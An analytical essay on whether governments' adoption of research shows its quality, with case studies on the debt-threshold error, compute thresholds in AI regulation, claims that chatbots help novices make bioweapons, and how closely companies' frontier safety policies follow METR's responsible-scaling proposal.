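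Readers could also have questioned the argument without doing any arithmetic, and a few did. In 2010 John Irons and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, criticized it in *Government Debt and Economic Growth*. They observed that the 90% line came from an arbitrary choice of groups, and that it would be odd if growth did not change as debt rose from 30% to 60% of GDP but fell as debt rose from 89% to 91%. They found that all the American years above 90% were in the 1940s, when the end of wartime spending explained the slump. Their statistical tests suggested that slow growth led to debt more than the reverse. They also complained that the data were not public.

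Ryan called the evidence conclusive three years later despite the critique, which may have been easy to dismiss because the institute opposed rapid spending cuts. The paper had also appeared in a conference issue of the *American Economic Review*, which did not put articles through the journal's usual peer review, but its readers mostly noticed the two famous names and the leading journal.

### Adopted good advice and an ignored warning

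A RAND study of bomber bases is the usual example of influential research that was also good. In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND where to build overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues instead asked how many bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack and reach their targets. They compared four arrangements and found that bombers stationed near the Soviet Union in wartime would be dangerously exposed. They concluded that it would be safer and cheaper to keep the bombers in the United States and use foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

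The Air Force accepted most of the RAND study's recommendations. Their adoption is moderately good evidence of the study's quality, because an Air Staff committee examined the analysis first and officers who disliked the conclusion had a chance to attack it. But the RAND team gave about ninety briefings to promote the study, so persistence partly explains its success.

The study also had critics. Wohlstetter developed it into a 1959 article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", in which he argued that deterrence depended on the forces that would survive an attack. *Air Force* magazine reprinted the article with a note from its editor, who agreed wholeheartedly with the thesis but rejected Wohlstetter's support for conventional forces, fearing that they would take money from the nuclear deterrent. Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, came to doubt that the balance had ever been delicate,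 since Soviet leaders would have needed an extraordinary reason to risk nuclear war.

No surprise attack ever tested the new arrangements, so people who call the study sound are judging its reasoning more than its results. The Gaither report used the same reasoning about vulnerable bombers, but combined it with a mistaken forecast of Soviet missiles. A reader who accepted the whole report because its analysis of bombers was good would have accepted the forecast too.

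In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The conference celebrated Alan Greenspan's long career as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Rajan argued that pay in finance rewarded managers for taking risks that produced steady profits in most years but occasionally very large losses. He said banks had kept some of these risks instead of selling them all to other investors. If losses made banks distrust each other, they might stop lending among themselves, which could endanger the whole system.

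Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the conference that he found the paper's basic premise "largely misguided". Central banks and regulators did little in response. Two years later banks did become reluctant to lend to each other, and in 2008 the financial system nearly collapsed.

Rajan presented a collapse as a possibility and did not predict its date or identify American mortgages as the trigger. His work was good because he described a plausible mechanism and was honest about his uncertainty, and readers could see both in 2005. The dismissal was very weak evidence about the paper's quality, since most of the audience had spent years supporting the policies he criticised.

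### Arguing from famous failures

The missile gap and the debt threshold show that policy uptake does not guarantee correctness. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a government would never adopt a report with a basic error. "Growth in a Time of Debt" also shows that many expert users can fail to make an easy check. The paper had been public for three years, and officials on two continents had cited it, before anyone published an explanation of its wrong averages.

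Famous failures cannot show how often governments adopt mistaken research, because people remember them for having failed. Suppose that governments have adopted 1,000 reports and that only the ten most embarrassing mistakes become famous. There would be ten famous mistakes whether 50 of the reports were wrong or 500. A foundation officer who read about all ten would not know whether the failure rate was 5% or 50%.

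A longer list of failures would add little, because critics looking for bad advice will keep finding it, just as think tanks can fill their annual reports with successes. Stories of ignored warnings are selected in a similar way. People remember Rajan's warning because the crisis came, but hardly anyone records the warnings that governments ignored without any harm. Eisenhower's refusal to adopt the Gaither report would be a famous blunder if the Soviets had built the missiles it predicted.

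To judge whether adoption is evidence of quality, the officer would need the true failure rate among both adopted and ignored reports. To get both rates, somebody has to choose the reports without knowing how they turned out.

### Evidence on how often influential findings fail

The closest thing to a failure rate for influential research comes from medicine, where researchers often repeat important trials. In 2005 John Ioannidis examined 45 clinical studies that claimed a treatment worked and had more than 1,000 citations each. Later research had contradicted seven of them, found weaker effects for another seven, and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly retested the other 11. About 41% of the 34 retested studies were wrong or exaggerated.

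Some widely adopted medical treatments have also failed later tests. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) identified 363 articles from ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than the alternative, or was worse, while 138 supported it. The true failure rate for established practices could be much lower, since researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt. Export controls are harder to evaluate than treatments, which doctors can test on thousands of patients.

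In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of papers from three large projects in which researchers had repeated published experiments from psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose results failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers whose results replicated. After a failed replication, only 12% of new citations acknowledged the failure.

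If this pattern were general, a high citation count would be evidence against a finding. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and interesting results also attract citations. They note that experts predict fairly well which experiments will replicate, so scientists may be able to recognise doubtful work and still publish and cite it. Similarly, officials may notice a study's sample size but give it little weight when they choose a policy.

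The result may not generalize. The difference was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where the project had repeated only 21 experiments and eight had failed, so a few very famous papers could have a big effect on the average. A much larger 2023 study by Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi, covering more than 14,000 psychology papers, found no relationship between a paper's citations and its chance of replicating. Papers that received more media attention were less likely to replicate. However, nobody had repeated most of the experiments. The study used a machine-learning model to estimate the chances from the text of each paper, so an error in the model could have hidden a real relationship.

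Both studies count citations by academics, mostly of laboratory experiments. The closest evidence about policy documents is the rough comparison with retracted papers, which modestly favoured cited work. Together, these studies suggest that a citation is at best modest evidence that a finding is true, and may be no evidence at all. None of them provides nearly enough evidence for the foundation officer to be confident in an adopted report.

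Nobody has published a comparable study of AI strategy research. A funder could start one by drawing a random sample of reports from a single year, some adopted and some ignored, and asking reviewers who didn't know which were which to check the calculations and sources. The reviewers could not yet judge whether most of the advice was right, but they would catch errors such as a miscalculated average, and the funder would learn whether adopted reports contained fewer of them.

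## AI governance ideas adopted quickly and later contested

AI policy has no settled failure comparable to the 90% debt threshold, partly because most of it is only a few years old. But governments adopted some ideas from AI strategy research within months, and critics have since called those ideas mistakes. There are four possible verdicts on such an idea:

- It was wrong when researchers proposed it.
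- It was right at the time but is now outdated.
- It was right, but governments implemented it badly.
- The evidence does not settle the question yet.

These verdicts should affect the foundation officer's opinion of the research differently. An idea that was wrong from the start counts against the researchers, provided they could have known better. Bad implementation counts mainly against the government. If the idea has become outdated, she should ask whether the researchers warned that it would.

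### Training compute as a legal trigger

In 2023 several governments wanted to regulate the most capable AI models before anyone knew exactly what those models could do. They needed a rule that developers could use to determine in advance whether the law applied to them, and they chose compute thresholds. A compute threshold triggers legal requirements when the computation used to train a model reaches a set amount, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

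A developer can estimate the number of operations used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the share of top speed they reach in practice. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a proposal from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, puts that share at 30–40%. At 35%, about 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips would take ten weeks to perform 10^25 operations, the number given in the Act.

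*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of regulating AI models by the computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models could do more harm. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Computation also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP training run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. Capability tests measure something closer to danger, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and developers can game them.

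The main rules and bills are:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | The governor vetoed it |
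| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The American order mostly required developers to give the government information. Those with models above the threshold had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The EU goes further by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

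### What researchers had published before the rules

Most of the detailed research came after the rules. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Heim and Koessler's defence and the best-known critique, by Sara Hooker, both appeared in 2024. Heim and Koessler called the academic literature scarce at that point.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists the earlier proposals. On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on "resources like compute". Three days later, Microsoft said a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry of large models in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Ten days before the order, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested a scheme for checking the customers of compute providers.

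The most important of the earlier papers was probably *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whose lead author was GovAI's Markus Anderljung. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, published four days before the order, called it the main paper proposing such regulation, so officials working on the subject probably knew of it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* was much more tentative than the laws that followed. It mentions 10^26 FLOP only as an example, and says of the various ways to identify dangerous models in advance, "we do not have a definite recommendation". It warns that better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same computation, and suggests a formula that would lower the threshold over time. But this wording comes from a revision dated 7 November 2023, eight days after the executive order. To credit the paper with the order's figure, one would have to find it in the July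 version, and even that would show only that officials could have taken it from there.

The EU moved almost as quickly. A compromise text included the 10^25 figure by 7 December 2023, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Negotiators reached a political agreement the next day, after what *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes as heavy lobbying. That paper credits proposals from the European Commission and the Spanish presidency with guiding the deal.

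In 2023 officials had reasonable arguments for some compute threshold, but little evidence for any particular number. They also had support from two companies that the rules would cover, which is some evidence that compliance would be bearable. The officer could infer from these adoptions that the idea was plausible and easy to write into law, but not that officials had compared 10^25 with 10^24 or 10^26 and found it better, since hardly anybody had published such a comparison.

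### The case against compute thresholds

Hooker then led the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her main objection, that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold. She called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her argument for policymakers, gives examples of small models outperforming large ones. Llama-3 8B, for instance, did better than Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. A smaller model can still use a lot of compute if it learns from more data, but this example holds for compute too. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens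 (words or parts of words) in the training data. Falcon 180B learned from about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B from about 15 trillion, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^23 operations, so Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of the compute.

However, both models were below even the EU's threshold. The example shows that compute is a poor way to rank models whose developers differ in skill or data, but it doesn't show that any model below the threshold was dangerous in 2024. Cohere also had a stake, because it would have to comply if its models crossed a threshold.

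Better algorithms are a more serious problem for compute thresholds. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer in October 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half of the EU's threshold and about a twentieth of the American one.

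Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times the original compute, so a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training a model further for a particular purpose typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the main run. A model also becomes more capable when it does more computation while answering a question, which adds nothing to its training total.

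OpenAI's GPT-5 is the most awkward case for training-compute thresholds. It was released in 2025, after GPT-4.5, and was more capable, but Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute. OpenAI had gained more from the later stages of training than from a larger main run. Anyone using training compute to decide which model needed closer attention would probably have picked the weaker one. Both models probably exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though, so it would still have covered them.

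A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In April 2025 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148). With 165 models to cover, a regulator that can examine ten carefully may only be able to collect paperwork.

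### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They describe training compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it correlates imperfectly with how well a model predicts text, which correlates imperfectly with what the model can do, which correlates imperfectly with harm. But they object that Hooker misrepresents how existing laws use the threshold. They think the threshold should only be a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

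Other laws also use numerical thresholds to decide where regulators should look. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that size.

The AI Act also provides for models that its training-compute threshold misclassifies. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. So a capable model trained with little compute does not show that the Act's approach is wrong, but it does mean that officials need another way to find such models.

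Heim and Koessler's defence depends on governments updating the threshold, and both the American order and the AI Act told officials to do so. But it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. A threshold meant to cover models above a certain level of capability should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as those models get bigger.

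Suppose that in December 2023 the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was right both for identifying models with a given level of capability and for identifying the largest training runs. On Epoch AI's estimate, better algorithms would divide the compute needed for the same capability by eight over the next two years, so by December 2025 the threshold for the first purpose should have been about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler say that the compute used for large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The leading runs would then be 16 times larger after two years, and the threshold for the second purpose should have been about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold was therefore probably out of date within two years for either purpose.

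The day after the EU's political agreement, the law professor Hacker (2023) objected that the 10^25 threshold was too high, because only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. By 2025 the more common complaint was that it was too low.

### Proposals to raise the European threshold

In 2025, the Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study in which Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They think the threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 covers too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggest a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also supports this idea, projecting that a threshold tied to the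 largest run would cover a fairly steady number of models, about 14 to 16 a year.

A moving threshold would stop the number of covered models from growing, but it could make the problem with GPT-5 worse. If one company trained an enormous model, the threshold would rise for everybody, and a more capable model that used less compute could fall below it. The EU would then depend more on its power to designate models individually.

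Erben and colleagues admit that the link between compute in the main training run and capability has weakened, and say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Heim, one of the study's four authors, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal with Egan, the 2024 defence with Koessler, and the article with Pistillo and colleagues, so these four publications are not independent endorsements. But he has changed his advice as the evidence changed, which is a better sign of quality than if all four publications had agreed.

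One of Heim's earlier assumptions did not last. In 2024, he and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much, and never more than about 14% in the large models that they knew of. They warned that the main run might become less important, but expected any such change to be gradual. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to later training and to long reasoning before it answered. In the 2025 study, Heim and his co-authors proposed counting all compute that directly contributes to the finished model's parameters.

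The Commission has been slower to respond. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The Commission would use those criteria to designate a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the old one. The EU amended the AI Act in July but left the threshold at 10^25. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the amendments gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses of AI but did not suspend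 or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

### Which verdict fits compute thresholds

The evidence best supports the view that compute thresholds were right when researchers proposed them, but that the numbers have since become outdated. In 2023 the models with the most training compute were also the most capable, and no other measure was available before training. The 10^25 threshold covered GPT-4 and its closest rivals, the models regulators most wanted to know about. Since then, better algorithms, later training and the growing number of large models have made the threshold less useful.

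Later criticism of these ideas doesn't count much against the early research, which had already warned of two problems by the autumn of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* described the problem with algorithms and offered a partial solution. *Regulating the AI Frontier* warned, before either government had acted, that defining frontier models by a fixed level of risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art.

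The EU arguably implemented a good idea badly. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and a study for the Commission's research centre recommended a specific change, but the number stayed the same. The Commission may have had reason to wait, since companies need to know which rules will apply to a model that takes months to plan and train. The American order lasted less than 15 months, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above its general threshold, so it did not show whether officials would have updated that threshold well.

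The order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models is the one most likely to have been wrong when proposed. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because researchers had not established that more compute reliably makes specialised biological models more capable. These models also need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so many more developers could exceed a threshold low enough to matter. This gives reason to doubt that officials had good evidence for the number, though it doesn't prove that no biological threshold could work.

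It is unclear whether training compute will remain useful even as a first filter. If companies keep making their best models with very large training runs, an updated threshold would probably work for some years. If more of a model's ability comes from computation after training, regulators will need another measure. They could base a threshold on a company's size or spending, but this would miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

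### Early claims about novices and biological weapons

Policymakers also took up the claim that language models would help people with little training make biological weapons, and did so before anyone had tested it properly. In June 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in which students without a scientific background asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The group concluded that such models would make the means of causing one widely accessible, including to people with little laboratory experience. In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

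By October the idea was in Executive Order 14110, whose definition of covered models included those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use biological weapons. California's SB 53 later listed expert-level help with such weapons among the catastrophic risks that developers must address, and AI companies put similar tests into their responsible scaling policies. None of these texts shows which evidence persuaded the people who wrote them. Amodei's testimony may have mattered more than the classroom exercise, and officials had worried about biological terrorism long before chatbots existed.

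Critics objected that the exercise had no comparison group. The students might have found the same information with a search engine, and knowing what to do does not mean being able to do it. In January 2024 RAND reported that teams planning a biological attack with a language model had not produced significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 people and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Both studies improved on the exercise by comparing people with and without a model, but they measured written answers and plans, not laboratory work.

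The most direct test so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work on harmless laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people in the language model group (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a near tripling. People with a language model did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance.

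Meanwhile, AI companies had started to treat some models as if they might give dangerous help. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with such weapons. In July OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies presented these decisions as precautions, so they don't prove the 2023 claims. They are also consistent with the trial, because a small chance of helping someone cause a pandemic can justify safeguards even if the average novice gets little benefit.

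The claim that chatbots gave novices substantial help in 2023 was probably wrong. The evidence for it was poor at the time, and if the much better models of 2025 showed no clear benefit in the laboratory, the earlier ones probably helped even less. The forecast that later models would give such help is still unsettled. Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from mid-2025 to mid-2026. The trial tested models from only the beginning of that period, and newer models are considerably more capable.

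Unlike the compute thresholds, these claims have not become outdated, because the concern behind them grows as models improve. Asking developers to test for the risk was also reasonable despite weak evidence, because testing is cheap. A larger trial with current models would help settle the forecast. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a language model, it would need about 640 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

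## When policy takes up a label without its substance

When AI companies test whether their models could help someone build biological weapons, they usually do so under a responsible scaling policy, a published document that links levels of model capability to safeguards. Twelve companies had such a policy by the end of 2025, though most call it something else, and the wider class is known as frontier safety policies. Few ideas from AI strategy research have spread so widely, but only some of these companies promise to stop developing a model they cannot make safe. A foundation officer who hears that twelve companies adopted the idea therefore still has to find out how much of it is in each policy.

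### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how much of an idea's substance survives when somebody adopts it. To measure it, the officer can list the parts the idea needs to work and mark each as kept, weakened or dropped in the adopted text. She can then mark each part again based on what the adopter does in practice, because a company can ignore its own policy or be more careful than the policy requires.

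The list should come from something the researchers published before anyone knew the results. If they write it afterwards, they can include whatever the adopter left out. A part belongs on the list if the idea would stop working without it. Suppose researchers propose that companies test each model for dangerous abilities and withhold any model that fails. A company that adopts only the tests has kept half of the proposal, but it can publish alarming results and release the model anyway. An overall score, such as four parts out of five, can therefore be misleading, and it is safer to report the mark for each part separately.

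Weakening part of a policy doesn't always make it worse. Anthropic's first policy called for full tests every three months. The company later changed the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. The change lowered fidelity but may well have improved the policy.

### Adopting a form and carrying on as before

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. A new department or written procedure brings legitimacy, and often money, whether or not it helps with the work. If following the procedure would interfere with the work, managers can keep it officially in place while staff ignore it. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. They thought decoupled organisations would keep their goals vague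 and avoid close inspection, since precise goals and inspections would both expose the gap between the formal structure and the actual work.

The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac later found that some American companies announced long-term incentive plans for their chief executives and then made little or no use of them. Investors tended to welcome the announcements anyway. If AI companies get similar credit for publishing a safety policy, the number of published policies will be poor evidence of what the companies do.

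Decoupling is a gap between the adopted text and practice, whereas dilution is a gap between the original proposal and the adopted text. A company can reduce decoupling by increasing dilution, if it rewrites an ambitious policy to match what it was going to do anyway.

### What METR proposed in 2023

The list of parts for this case comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It wanted each policy to have five parts:

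- **Limits.** The developer specifies which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue with its current protections.
- **Evaluations.** It tests models often enough to catch early warning signs.
- **Safeguards.** It states which protections it needs, such as security against theft of the model.
- **A commitment to pause.** If capabilities pass the limits and protections can't catch up quickly, it stops making its models more capable.
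- **Accountability.** Outsiders can verify that it keeps its commitments, and it does not change them hastily or in secret.

METR allowed one exception to the pause. A developer could continue if competitors' models posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

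METR published the proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after the first policy, from Anthropic (2023), took effect, so Anthropic cannot have been following the published text. The similarities are not a coincidence, though, because METR had already been consulting with several organisations. The list is still a useful standard because METR wrote it long before anyone had a failure to excuse.

### Three companies' policies in 2025

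METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contains long extracts from companies' policies as of December 2025. The marks below are judgments, and another reader could dispute several of them.

| Part | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Evaluations | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Safeguards | Kept for near-term risks | Kept for near-term risks | Weakened |
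| Commitment to pause | Kept, with an exception | Weakened | Weakened |
| Accountability | Kept | Weakened | Weakened |

All three companies named dangerous capabilities and promised to test for them. They differed more on what would happen after a bad result.

OpenAI's first framework had a fairly sharp rule, which METR quotes in the March 2025 edition of its comparison. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. In the second version, OpenAI promised not to deploy a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk. An internal group advises on whether they do, but the chief executive, or somebody he chooses, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable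 safeguards. It retained one firm commitment, to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind described when it would consider a dangerous model acceptable, but gave the conditions only as examples. One is that the model's security matches that of similarly capable models, which would be easy to meet if the whole industry had poor security. METR counts this passage as a condition for halting development, although the passage contains no promise to halt anything.

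Practice is harder to assess than text, because an outsider needs to know whether the company ran its tests before release, whether the promised safeguards were ready, and whether a bad result ever delayed a model. Anthropic has the best-documented example. In May 2025 it followed its policy by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It also says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers. This is reasonable evidence against pure decoupling, though it comes mostly from the company itself.

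In the same month, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that its main concern was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but when a company narrows a standard just as it comes into force, outsiders can't easily judge whether it met the original one.

### The Seoul commitments and the twelve policies

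At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a policy by March 2025. METR had added no others by December, although it notes that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

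METR went through the twelve policies and recorded which elements each one contained:

| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
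| Accountability | 10 | 12 |

None of these counts fell, which suggests that fidelity was improving, but METR counted only whether an element was present, so a weak version counted as much as a strong one. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. NVIDIA mentioned "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without defining what would make a pause necessary, and METR counted the two equally.

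xAI set a numerical condition for deployment, which looks stricter than most. On a test of honesty called MASK, its model had to be dishonest less than half of the time. A model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would therefore pass.

In METR's December count, the policies of four companies (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) had no conditions for halting development. All four had publicly promised such conditions by signing the Seoul commitments, but left them out of the policies they wrote to carry out that promise.

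Governments have since adopted parts of the idea. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, so the code keeps something like the pause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them decide whether it includes a pause.

### What independent graders found

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure strength as well as presence. They work, or worked, at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies handle risk. They scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and organise responsibility for them. They published all 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so readers can check them.

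Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

These scores measure fidelity to METR's proposal only indirectly. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier paper, which drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That paper's lead author also worked on the grading. METR didn't ask for everything a nuclear plant does, so a policy could include all five parts of METR's proposal and still score low. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do.

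Their comments on particular parts are more useful here. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pauses, and left it unclear who could veto a release. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Meyer and Rowan would expect vague goals and little inspection in a decoupled organisation, but the scores can't show whether decoupling is the cause, because one would expect the same in a field where nobody yet knows how to write precise rules.

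SB 53 may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, so the fines don't apply to its more ambitious voluntary promises.

The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, instead asks a panel of experts to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. In its summer 2025 index, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In both gradings, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, but even its policy had large gaps.

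### Anthropic's third version

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was the closest to METR's proposal. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that version with a complete rewrite, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

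| Part | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Two thresholds for AI that does AI research, plus thresholds for weapons | Only the higher research threshold, a new category for sabotage by AI, and no nuclear or radiological weapons | Mixed |
| Evaluations | Full tests after a large rise in performance or six months of improvements | A report on risks every three to six months, with fewer details fixed in advance | Mixed |
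| Safeguards | Required in advance for higher capability levels, though vague for the highest | Existing ones kept, most stronger ones now recommendations for the whole industry | Weakened |
| Commitment to pause | General, with an exception for reckless competitors | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards | Mostly dropped |
| Accountability | A responsible officer and a yearly outside review of procedures | The same, plus published risk reports and outside review in some cases | Strengthened |

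One safeguard that became a recommendation is security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would make a full case for safety.

The new Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If that argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve it. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it will grade itself. It says these goals are not "hard commitments".

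Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call the risk low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Federal policy had meanwhile shifted from safety towards competitiveness. The most demanding safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement, since RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

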